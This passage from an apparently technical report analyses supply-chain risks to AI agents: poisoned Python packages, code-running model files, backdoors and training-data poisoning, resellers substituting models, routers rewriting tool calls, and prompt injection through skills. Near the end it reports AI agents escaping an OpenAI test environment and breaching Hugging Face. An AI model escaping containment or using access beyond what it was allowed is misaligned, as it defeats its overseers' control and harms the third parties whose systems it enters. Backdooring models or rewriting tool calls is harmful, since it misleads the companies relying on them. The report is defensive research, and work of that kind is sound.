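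After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, short-lived publishing credentials and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October, and the Docker images were poisoned that month too.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises LiteLLM's analysis of the causes. In May, somebody at LiteLLM put a master key in a public code repository. The key gave access to the company's experimental platform for running agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled this one. On 10 October, the attackers used it to enter the platform, where they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform needed a token only to propose code changes,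 so one with far fewer permissions would have been enough.

The attackers used the owner's access to obtain two engineers' tokens. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could release a version together. The attackers used one token to start the release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM said its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware, so the valid signature did not protect users.

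The October malware also ran every time Python started. According to the security firm Wiz, it searched the proxy's database for the table of stored provider keys, and within about four and a half hours the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, the package that installs Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the period of risk at 20:35 to roughly 21:20 UTC. PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Two minutes later, the attackers uploaded 1.26.2, which stayed available for about eight minutes.

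The second upload is worrying because it means the attackers still had access after the first package was removed. Microsoft had had this problem before. In May, attackers poisoned another of its Python packages, Durable Task, and in June they used the same contributor's account to plant malware in a Microsoft code repository. StepSecurity concluded that either someone had failed to replace all of the contributor's credentials or the attackers had stolen them again. No public evidence links those attacks to the one in November.

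The malware again used a .pth file. The agent-framework package mainly installs other packages, and the attackers' version still installed Microsoft's genuine core package. The framework therefore kept working normally, and a developer who tested the agent would have seen nothing unusual.

Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes malware that could read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes. This made it harder to contain, because secrets belonging to other programs were also at risk.

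It also requested new tokens from cloud services. A build system on Microsoft's Azure cloud often has no stored password. Azure recognises the machine and issues a short-lived token on request, and code running on the machine can make the same request. If the requests succeed, changing every stored password is not enough, because tokens already issued stay valid for a time. StepSecurity noted that the code attempted these requests, but that nobody has confirmed they succeeded.

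Microsoft has said little publicly. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that Microsoft told the news site The Register it had made some repositories private while it reviewed them and was taking steps to protect customers. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* adds that Microsoft urged affected developers to rebuild their environments and replace every credential, and that at the end of November it couldn't say when the framework's source code would be public again. Microsoft didn't explain in either statement how the attackers were able to publish. Outside researchers suspect that the attackers took over an account with publishing permission.

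### Estimating the number of installations

A package's usual download rate gives a first estimate of how many people installed a malicious version. Agent-framework is downloaded about 190,000 times a month, or 4.4 times a minute, which is about 200 downloads in 45 minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates around 150, but at its hourly rate, that covers only the first version's 31 minutes. Adding the second version's eight minutes brings the estimate to about 190.

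The LiteLLM attacks provide a way to test this method, because counts of the malicious downloads exist.

| Malicious versions | Time on PyPI | Usual downloads, all versions | Expected downloads in that time, all versions | Counted downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min | 15–20 million a week | 226,000–302,000 | Over 119,000 |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 h 44 min | About 23 million a week | 237,000 | About 49,000 |
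| agent-framework, November | About 45 min | About 190,000 a month | 200 | Unknown |

In March, the method would have overestimated the malicious downloads by a factor of about two, mainly because the usual rate includes downloads of older, pinned versions. PyPI used this gap to estimate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. If the same share applied to agent-framework, the estimate of 200 would fall to between 80 and 100, though its users may have quite different pinning habits.

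The October count is about a fifth of the expected total. LiteLLM's users may have started to pin more carefully after March, but the comparison is too rough to establish that, because the two counts come from different sources and download rates vary by hour and day of the week.

Download counts can also overstate or understate the number of victims. One build system may fetch a package hundreds of times a day, and security firms download new releases to inspect them. But a company with its own package store may download a version once and distribute it to a thousand machines. The 119,000 downloads in March average about 48 for each of the 2,488 domains in the stolen archive, which suggests that downloads far exceed the number of organisations affected, even if the archive holds only part of what the attackers took.

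How often a system installs packages makes a large difference to its risk. Take a build that always fetches the latest LiteLLM. If it runs every hour, it was certain to pick up malware in both March and October. If it runs once a day at a random time, its chance of hitting the March window was 152 minutes out of 1,440, or 10.6%, and its chance of hitting the October window was 7.2%. The chance of at least one hit is

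1 − (1 − 0.106) × (1 − 0.072) ≈ 17%

A developer who installed the latest version by hand once a month, also at random times, had about a 0.6% chance of installing a compromised version over the year. Real builds tend to run at fixed times, and a nightly build at 02:00 UTC would have missed both attacks. Still, the calculation helps explain why Aikido considers automated builds the most exposed. They install often, nobody watches them, and they tend to hold the credentials for publishing software.

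The agent-framework attack is worth taking seriously despite its small numbers, because one well-placed victim among the 80 could give attackers a route to many more. LiteLLM's pipeline was a single user of Trivy, and through it the attackers reached more than a hundred thousand downloads.

### Flaws in honest code

Attackers don't need to compromise a project's supply chain if flaws in its own code already let them in. LiteLLM, for example, has published details of several flaws that it or outside researchers found in its proxy during 2026. Each has a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability.

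| Flaw | Input the attacker controls | What it allowed | What the attacker needed | Stable version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | The API key sent with a request | Adding commands to a database query | Access to a proxy running 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-30623 | The command that starts a tool server | Running commands on the proxy's machine | A valid LiteLLM key | 1.83.7 |
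| CVE-2026-48710 | The part of a web request that names the site it is for | Using protected management functions without logging in | A proxy that accepts any site name, among other conditions | 1.84.0 |

The database flaw, CVE-2026-42208, allowed SQL injection, the older attack that David C contrasted with prompt injection. When an agent sends a request, the proxy checks the agent's key against its database. The flaw let text in the key become part of the database command. Because the flaw was in the check itself, an attacker probably would not have needed a valid key. The proxy can also store its provider keys in the database, so the flaw could in principle have exposed the same keys that the October malware searched for.

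The tool-server flaw, CVE-2026-30623, came from combining Anthropic's MCP library with LiteLLM's proxy. The library can start a local tool server by running whatever command the application gives it, which is reasonable if the command comes from the developer. But LiteLLM's proxy let anyone with an ordinary key define a new tool server, so a person with permission to use a model could also run commands on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM fixed this by limiting the function to administrators. It correctly stresses that outsiders without a key could never use the flaw, but hundreds of employees and agents may hold keys to a gateway, and any of those keys can leak.

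Another flaw, CVE-2026-35030, let attackers bypass the login, but only on proxies where an administrator had turned on a login method that was off by default. A company can't tell from package versions alone whether a flaw like this affects it, because it also has to know how each proxy is configured.

These notices are good evidence of what an attacker could have done but much weaker evidence of whether anyone did it, because maintainers have little to report when an attacker uses a flaw quietly. They also don't show how quickly users installed the fixes. The March download figures are a rough guide to that. If 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically, the other 50–60% would have received a security fix only after somebody changed a version number.

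Publishing a fix can increase the danger for users who are slow to install it. LiteLLM argues that attackers with AI agents can now use a public patch as a "blueprint" for exploiting the flaw. It therefore plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. Users of that registry would have more time to update, but everyone else would run the flawed version for longer without knowing about the flaw.

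### Delaying and updating

Delaying updates and installing them quickly are hard to reconcile because malicious releases and security fixes both arrive as new versions of packages the company already trusts. On the first day, it may not be obvious which of the two a new version is.

After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier and published a list of versions it had checked and found free of the malware. But 1.82.6 also contained the database flaw, which LiteLLM disclosed later and which affects every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Anyone who ran the proxy and stayed on 1.82.6 was safe from TeamPCP's malware but open to attack through the key check. Upgrading to 1.83.0, the first release from LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline, wouldn't have helped, because LiteLLM didn't fix the flaw until 1.83.7.

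The timescales suggest a one-day delay in installing new releases as a middle course. The malicious LiteLLM, Telnyx and agent-framework versions were each on PyPI for less than four hours, so this delay would have kept all of them out. It would also postpone security fixes by a day. That adds little to the time a serious flaw has been in the code, which is usually weeks or months before anyone announces it, but the added day may be the most dangerous because attackers now know where to look.

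PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing ordinary releases but installing security fixes at once. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, make this exception by default. The exception's safety depends on how a tool identifies a security fix. A separately published advisory is stronger evidence than the release's own notes, because an attacker with a stolen publishing token couldn't easily produce an advisory but could write "urgent security fix" in the notes.

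Maintainers can make the choice easier by also adding a fix to older versions. When LiteLLM strengthened its fix for the login bypass, CVE-2026-48710, it released the change for four version lines. A cautious company could then install a small update to the version it had already tested, without taking on months of unrelated new code. It would still have to check that the update was genuine.

### Guardrails in the same process

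An agent's guardrails normally inspect prompts, the model's replies and proposed tool calls. The malware in LiteLLM and agent-framework read files and environment variables and sent them out over its own network connection, so a guardrail would have had nothing to inspect. A .pth file also runs before the guardrail has loaded. Malware written to target agents could also switch the guardrail off, since every library in a process can normally change what the others do.

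Attacks that exploit accidental flaws often bypass guardrails too. In the database flaw, the harmful text was in the key, which the proxy checks before it processes the prompt. A guardrail is more likely to stop an attack when the harmful input must pass through the model first, as when a planted instruction leads the model to propose a tool call that triggers a flaw in the tool. The guardrail may flag such a call as suspicious, but if it misses one and the attacker gains control of the process, the attacker also controls the guardrail.

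Guardrails can also introduce flaws. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that when a customer's guardrail returned the full request it had inspected, LiteLLM copied that request into its logs, including the secret keys in plain text. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the company's monitoring data could read the keys. A control outside the process, such as a rule on the host machine that allows connections only to approved addresses, could have stopped the March malware from sending its stolen keys to an address that no LiteLLM user had approved, though it would not have prevented the logging leak.

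## Risks carried by third-party models

The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM and agent-framework hid their code in packages. The invoice agent also depends on two models that its owner didn't make, and a package scanner checks neither. The small open-weight model that reads the attachments may arrive in a file that runs code, or its publisher may have trained it to misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The hosted model may not be the one the company is paying for. Anyone who runs a gateway between the agent and the hosted model can read and rewrite the messages they exchange.

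### Model files that run code

A trained model consists of large arrays of numbers and a description of how they fit together. Developers often save models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call almost any Python function. An attacker can add an instruction that starts a program. The program runs while the file loads, before anyone prompts the model, and the model may work normally afterwards.

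PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, uses pickle in its standard save function. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) illustrates the danger with an altered PyTorch file that tries to delete everything on the machine's disk when someone loads it.

The safetensors format removes this risk from the weights file. The file contains the arrays and a short header with their names, number types and dimensions. The loader copies the numbers into memory and does not run any code from the file.

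Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face were still rising, partly because publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old file beside the new one. Repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month. That figure overstates the exposure because many of those users probably loaded only the safetensors version, but programs can still load the pickle file.

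Malicious files seem to be rare. For *Models Are Codes* (2024), researchers spent three months scanning a copy of Hugging Face held by the Chinese company Ant Group, using automated code analysis followed by manual review. They found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the models, 76 used Pickle or one of its variants, and the other 15 used a Keras feature that lets a model file include custom code. The study's breakdown of file formats implies that the collection held about 659,000 models, so roughly one in 7,200 was malicious if the scan covered them all.

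That rate is two years old and probably too low, because a scanner finds only what its rules describe. Hugging Face's own scanner has the same limitation because it uses lists of allowed and forbidden patterns to flag dangerous ones. Such lists are never complete, as *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out, so an attacker can evade the scanner with a single harmful function that nobody has listed.

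Safetensors also protects only the weights, and a model download usually includes other files. Some models have a design that the standard loading library doesn't support, so the publisher supplies Python code and the user turns on a setting that lets it run. That code can reach all four of the invoice agent's credentials.

Natanzi and Tang also list malicious adapters and manipulated tokenizers among the packaging risks. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task, so a malicious one can add hidden behaviour to a base model that the company has already tested. A tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. A manipulated one could change the digits of an account number even if the model copied them correctly.

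Chat templates carry a similar risk. A template arranges the system instructions and the conversation into a single prompt, so an attacker who edits the template can add a sentence to every prompt. The weights would stay as the original developer released them, so checking only the weights file would not reveal the edit.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that fine-tuned agent models on public hubs can contain backdoors. A backdoor is stored in the same weights that make the model useful, so a malware scanner has no separate code to find.

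The invoice agent's small model has no credentials and can't call tools, but a backdoor in it could still redirect money. Suppose the model's publisher trained it to return a certain account number whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. The hosted model would receive the false bank details as ordinary data and might schedule the payment, even with the framework and the accounting server working correctly.

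An attacker may be able to compromise a model without publishing it, by slipping poisoned documents into its training data. *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports how many documents this took in tests by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

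If 250 documents are enough to poison a model at any size of training set, adding more data doesn't protect the model the way it would if attackers had to control a fixed percentage of the data. But gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to alter bank details selectively. The models were also much smaller than the leading hosted ones, and an attacker still has to get the documents past the developer's data filters. The publisher of a fine-tuned model faces none of these obstacles, because it chooses the training data.

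Testing is a weak defence against a deliberate trigger. If the company runs 3,000 ordinary invoices through the model and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar invoices is below about 0.1%. But this is little evidence of how the model will handle an invoice written by the attacker, who knows the trigger and can use it every time. The company can't test every possible trigger either. A trigger of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10¹⁶ possible forms, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 317,000 years.

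Someone who has a model's weights can look for backdoors by tracing how its internal values respond to different inputs and searching for inputs that have an abnormally large effect. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a known one, they can also see which weights changed. These methods may expose some backdoors, but all fine-tuning changes weights, so a change alone isn't evidence of a backdoor. A search that finds nothing may have missed a backdoor because it used the wrong method.

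Inspecting a model file can show that it contains no code and is identical to one tested earlier, but not that the model will behave well on untested inputs. Customers can't inspect the weights of a hosted model. For payments, a company needs a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as comparing the account number the model extracted with the one on file for the supplier.

### Names on a model hub

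A model's name is poor evidence of who made it. In 2026, an attacker published a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. infosecge's *Fake OpenAI Model on HuggingFace Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reports that the repository reached the site's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads before people realised that it installed credential-stealing malware. Some of those downloads may have been automated, possibly by the attacker to push the repository up the list. Even so, the case shows why the small share of malicious files is only partly reassuring, since one malicious file can attract far more users than thousands of obscure good ones.

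A model's name can also come to point to a different publisher's file. Programs usually refer to a model by the publisher's account name and the model's name. If a publisher deletes its account and the hub lets somebody else register the same account name, an unchanged program will fetch the new owner's file.

Altered copies of popular models are harder to judge. People fine-tune a popular model for new tasks or compress it to run on smaller machines, then publish the result under a name that includes the original's. Uploaders choose these names themselves, so a name doesn't prove which model a copy came from. The company can record a hash of the file it tested to make sure the agent keeps loading that file, but the hash doesn't show how the uploader made it.

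### Whether an API serves the model it advertises

A company that uses a hosted model sends the model's name with each request. It has to trust that the service runs that model, because it has no model file whose hash it can check. Two studies in 2026 tested resellers by comparing their answers with those of the official APIs.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to proprietary models in regions where the developer doesn't offer it, use their own keys, and don't disclose how they obtain the model. The study found 17 such services, which academics had used in 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the paper was written.

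Researchers tested three popular resellers in depth, with eight models on each. One test, fingerprinting, compared a reseller's answers to chosen prompts with different models' known answer patterns. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed and another three deviated substantially. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers.

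Fingerprints are statistical, so a failed one is evidence of a substituted model but doesn't prove it. The low MedQA scores don't identify the cause either. The three resellers may share a supplier, or each may have chosen a similar cheap model. A shared supplier is plausible, because *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites measurements by Ji and colleagues in which 39 reseller endpoints had access to the same stores of recently processed prompts.

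In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through the reseller and through the official API, and flagged the reseller if the difference in results was unlikely to be chance. In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so the evidence that cheap resellers are worse is suggestive but not strong.

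The researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven had gained or lost a flag.

| Reseller and model | Advertised price | Correct answers, reseller | Correct answers, official API | Gap in first round | Gap in second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R20, Claude Opus 5 | Below official | 40.9% | 100% | 59.1 points | 58.3 points |
| R11, Claude Opus 5 | Below official | 41.8% | 99.2% | 57.4 points | 28.0 points |
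| R17, GPT-6 Astra | Below official | 71.2% | 95.2% | 24.0 points | 3.2 points |
| R02, GPT-6 Astra | Same as official | 99.2% | 96.8% | −2.4 points | 24.8 points |
| R15, Claude Opus 5 | Below official | 95.8% | 97.5% | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |

R02 is the most worrying case for a careful buyer. It charged full price and at first performed slightly better than the official API, so a company that tested it once would have had good reason to trust it.

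Passing the test also doesn't rule out substitution. Wu and colleagues checked the method by mixing official answers with answers from cheaper models. When a quarter came from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GLM-4.5-Flash, the test flagged every mixture. When answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper GPT-6 model, replaced a quarter of Astra's, the test flagged only 4% of mixtures, and even at half it missed more than a fifth. A reseller could therefore send a substantial share of its traffic to a cheaper model from the same family with little risk of detection. A flag doesn't prove substitution either, because added instructions or different settings can also change the answers.

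In the first round, four resellers returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off. None did so in the second round, but an agent should still reject such calls in its own code rather than rely on the setting in the request. Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At the upper end, the excess is larger than the average agent request on OpenRouter. The resellers may have counted tokens differently, or they may have added text to the prompt, in which case the model would be following instructions that the developer had never seen.

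Buying directly from the developer removes the reseller, but the developer can still change the model. In Wu and colleagues' first-round collections, the official Astra API answered between 95.2% and 99.2% of the questions correctly. Each collection had 125 answers, so the difference is only five answers and could be chance. This suggests that a test of this size would catch a much weaker replacement but probably miss a modest update. It also wouldn't measure resistance to prompt injection, so the company has to repeat its security tests too, as it would after switching models.

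### What a router can read and change

Researchers call a third-party gateway service a router or relay. The router's connections to the agent and to the model's provider are both encrypted, but the router has to decrypt each request before forwarding it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the full prompt, the model's reply, and the input and output of every tool are readable text inside the router, and that the agent can't tell whether the reply it receives is the one the provider sent.

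A dishonest router operator can search the traffic for passwords and keys without changing anything. The operator can also add an instruction to the prompt or edit the tool call that the model returns. If the hosted model proposes paying a supplier, the operator could replace the account number and leave the rest of the call intact. The altered call would have the right tool name and format, so the invoice agent's framework would have no basis for rejecting it.

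Liu, Shou and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). They bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for suspicious files, processes and network connections. They also planted credentials in the traffic, set to alert them if anyone used one.

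| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

These are minimum figures. Two of the free routers that injected code did so only under certain conditions: one waited until it had handled 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents that ran without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had conditions that the researchers never met. Planted credentials also reveal theft only when someone tries to use them, so the researchers could not detect a router that stored them without using them.

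The paid routers aren't necessarily safer. Their rate was 3.6% (one in 28), compared with 2% for the free ones, but a single case is too few to show which group is less safe. The sample comes mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the rates don't apply to large cloud companies or established services such as OpenRouter.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 responses from the 20 resellers they tested, but this doesn't rule out malicious resellers. If the responses were independent, the rate of malicious responses would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. They aren't independent, because an honest reseller's responses will all be clean. Finding no malicious resellers among 20 is compatible, at the same confidence level, with as many as 14% of resellers being malicious. The test also used single requests with no agent or credentials involved, so it could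 have missed attacks that start only when there is something worth stealing.

An honest router may pass requests on to a dishonest one, because resellers buy from other resellers and the customer chooses only the first. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by setting up poorly secured relays as decoys, which other people added to their own routes. The researchers could see 440 Codex sessions and 99 credentials through the decoys. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker in the same position could have run commands on those users' machines.

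The four agents that Liu and colleagues tested, including Codex and Claude Code, had no way to detect an altered reply. Rewritten commands reached the agents in a valid form in 100% of cases, and commands with a swapped package name did in 99.6%, though a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped either kind from running. A provider could fix this by signing each tool call so that the agent can verify it, but the researchers knew of no major provider that did. Signatures wouldn't stop a router from reading secrets in the prompt.

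An established router has a reputation to lose and a contract that customers can enforce, but it has the same technical access as any other router. A provider's promise not to keep prompts doesn't cover the router's logs. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, OpenRouter says storing prompts and replies is optional, though it keeps other data about each request. The paper includes no test of whether the providers behind OpenRouter respect users' privacy settings.

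Companies can avoid third-party routers by running their own gateway, but then they have to protect the keys in it. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw, made public in August 2026, that let anyone with a login make the gateway send its provider keys to an address they chose.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Stolen provider keys are easy to sell because access to good models is expensive and, in some countries, unavailable. Business Standard reports on an investigation by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, into what it calls token jacking, where "token" means an access credential. Attackers collect long-lived API keys and use them to run models themselves or to supply resellers. The resellers pass customers' requests through intermediaries known as transfer stations and often charge far less than the official price.

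The owner of a stolen key pays for the attacker's usage. Unit 42 found companies that had run up millions of dollars in charges before they discovered the theft. Developer accounts are particularly attractive to attackers because companies often give them high spending limits to encourage experiments. Some of these accounts can also create new keys, so cancelling the stolen one may not end the attacker's access.

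Liu and colleagues tested this market by leaking an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used the key to run 100 million tokens through GPT-5.4, and the researchers could see more than seven Codex sessions. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key. Still, the experiment shows that customers of a cheap service may be exposing their prompts to people they have never dealt with.

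Tests of model identity don't detect stolen access, because a reseller with a stolen key can deliver the genuine model at a low price and pass every comparison with the official API. The service will last until the key's owner notices the bill or the provider cancels the key, and then every agent that relies on it will stop working. To find out whether a discount is legitimate, a company has to ask where the reseller gets its access.

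### The breach of Hugging Face

Most of the studies of model files above examined only Hugging Face, because it is the largest public collection of trained models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, some of them on other companies' systems.

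The agents got in through the kind of code that can accompany a model or dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited a loader that ran code supplied with the data and a flaw in how the system handled a template in the dataset's settings. From there, the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

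Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also said it had verified its published packages and container images as clean. The second statement is stronger because a company can compare a limited number of its own packages with known good copies. The first depends on how thoroughly the company could check a vast number of user uploads.

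Philipp Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the fuller account that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The agents read five customer datasets and an object containing 136 keys, and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its code and no unauthorised packages that had reached users.

The agents apparently left public models alone, but they appear to have been looking for answers to their test, so this is weak evidence that an attacker who wanted to poison those models would have failed. It would also be wrong to assume that such an attacker would have succeeded, because permission to write to some internal repositories doesn't necessarily give someone the ability to replace a popular model unnoticed.

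The main problem for the hub's users was that most of them had to rely on Hugging Face's account of the breach. If the invoice company had recorded the hash of its small model before July and stored it outside the hub, it could have compared any new download with the version it had tested. A hash fetched from the hub after the breach would have been much less useful, since an attacker able to replace the file might also have replaced the hash. If the company already had its own copy of the model, the agent could have kept running without contacting the hub.

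During the investigation, Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident.

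## Skills and tool servers added after deployment

A company usually chooses its framework and models before it deploys an agent. Skills and tool servers often come later, and the person who adds one may be an office worker rather than a developer. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) suggests that such a person may think they are connecting their agent to Slack when they are running a stranger's code with their own permissions.

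### How they enter a running agent

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains instructions for the model on when to use the skill and a template for the command that runs its script. The model fills in details such as a date or a supplier's name, which may come from the user or from an email the agent is reading. The framework then runs the command with the user's privileges.

A tool server's tool descriptions and replies become part of the model's prompt. A skill or tool server may need only a sentence of text to do harm, whereas a package has to run code. More than half of the skills on ClawHub contain no executable code, so a scanner that looks for malicious code has nothing to examine in them. Tool descriptions are also easy to miss because, according to Errico and colleagues, many applications don't display them by default.

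A text-only skill has no process or credentials of its own, but it can tell the agent to use any tool the agent has. The invoice agent's mismatch skill could tell the agent to request a payment through the accounting server, even though the skill has no access to the accounting token. Unit 42 describes this as a lack of isolation between the skill and the agent's authority. A local tool server adds the risks of an ordinary program. In 2025, Claude Desktop and Cursor ran these servers without a sandbox by default.

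A remote server can also change after the company has approved it, and the company has no file to pin to a fixed version. Errico and colleagues found that almost all MCP applications turned on new tools as soon as a server offered them. If a code-hosting server added a tool for deleting repositories, the agent could use it without anyone's approval. A listing in the official MCP registry is little reassurance, because publishers had to prove control of a GitHub repository or a web domain, but nobody reviewed their code.

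### The ClawHub study

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, studied mistakes by honest authors in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. The attacker they had in mind can't alter the skill or the user's request, and can only plant instructions in something the agent reads, such as an invoice. The study had four stages:

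1. Software screened the registry for four risks: dependencies with known vulnerabilities, unsafe code in the skill itself, risky installation instructions, and code that prints credentials, which then end up in the prompt.
2. One researcher reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand, and a second independently checked samples of them.
3. The researchers tried to exploit 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, using harmless test commands.
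4. They ran 200 other flagged skills with a live agent and planted a test command in the content it read.

| Risk | Skills flagged by software | Skills confirmed | Successful attacks in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability in a dependency | 1,555 | 47 in which agent input can reach it | 0 of 14 |
| Flaw in the skill's own code | 848 | 315 | 21 of 22 |
| Risky installation instruction in SKILL.md | 3,440 | About 910, partly estimated from samples | Not tested |
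| Credential printed in the output | 433 | 22 | 3 of 4 |

Vulnerable dependencies appear in 1,555 skills, or 49.6% of the skills whose dependencies the software could resolve to exact versions. These 1,555 are only 3.2% of the registry because most skills don't declare any dependencies.

In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one of these vulnerabilities was already public when the skill was published. The typical already-public vulnerability had been known for 676 days, and a fixed version nearly always existed. Li and colleagues contrast this with npm, where earlier research found that 93% of vulnerabilities entered projects before anyone had disclosed them. The 78.3% figure overstates the contrast, because a skill counts if it has even one old vulnerability. If each combination of skill and vulnerability is counted separately, 58.5% were already public, still far above npm's 7%.

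Five skill authors published lists of every Python package on their computers, and those lists account for 85.8% of the vulnerable exact Python pins. Six months later, 55% of the affected skills had a new version, but authors had removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases.

### Alerts and reachable flaws

An attacker can exploit a vulnerable dependency only if the skill loads the package and the attacker's text reaches the faulty function. Most of the alerts did not meet the first condition. The study counted 21,012 skill-vulnerability pairs, and the skill imported the vulnerable package at runtime in only 24% of them. Many skills listed packages they never used.

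The manual review found a path from agent input to the vulnerable function in 47 skills, or 3.0% of the 1,555. (The paper's table for the review starts from 1,419 skills, which would make the share 3.3%.) Most of these were minor. Fifteen of the 47 could leak a password only if the user kept a particular kind of password file, and only five had a type of vulnerability that the researchers considered relevant to agents, such as one that lets an attacker run code.

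Flaws in the skills' own code were much more serious. One skill sends extracts from an e-book to a model, asks it to write a function that finds the chapters, and runs the returned code with full access to the machine. An instruction hidden in the book can therefore determine what code runs, even though every step works as the skill's author intended.

A reviewer working through a scanner's alerts would have to check about 33 skills with dependency alerts to find one with a reachable vulnerability (1,555 ÷ 47). For alerts about the skill's own code, the reviewer would have to check fewer than three (848 ÷ 315). Li and colleagues recommend that registries deal with alerts about a skill's own code first, and the evidence supports this.

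Old dependencies can still be a risk. "Reachable" here means reachable through the content an agent handles, but one of the 14 dependency vulnerabilities in the sandbox test could be attacked by a remote computer connecting to the skill. A later version of a skill may also start using a function that earlier versions didn't use.

In the sandbox tests, the researchers chose many of the cases to cover different kinds of flaw and fed the test commands directly to the skill. The 21 successes out of 22 show that these flaws can be exploited once the attacker's text reaches the skill, but not how often the text gets there. The 14 failures are too few to give a rate. Even if the cases had been a random sample, no successes in 14 would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 19%.

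About 910 skills had a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, compared with only about 40 that had one in a separate installer, so a review that checks only installers would miss most of these skills. The framework doesn't run the installer automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill and may follow the instructions there.

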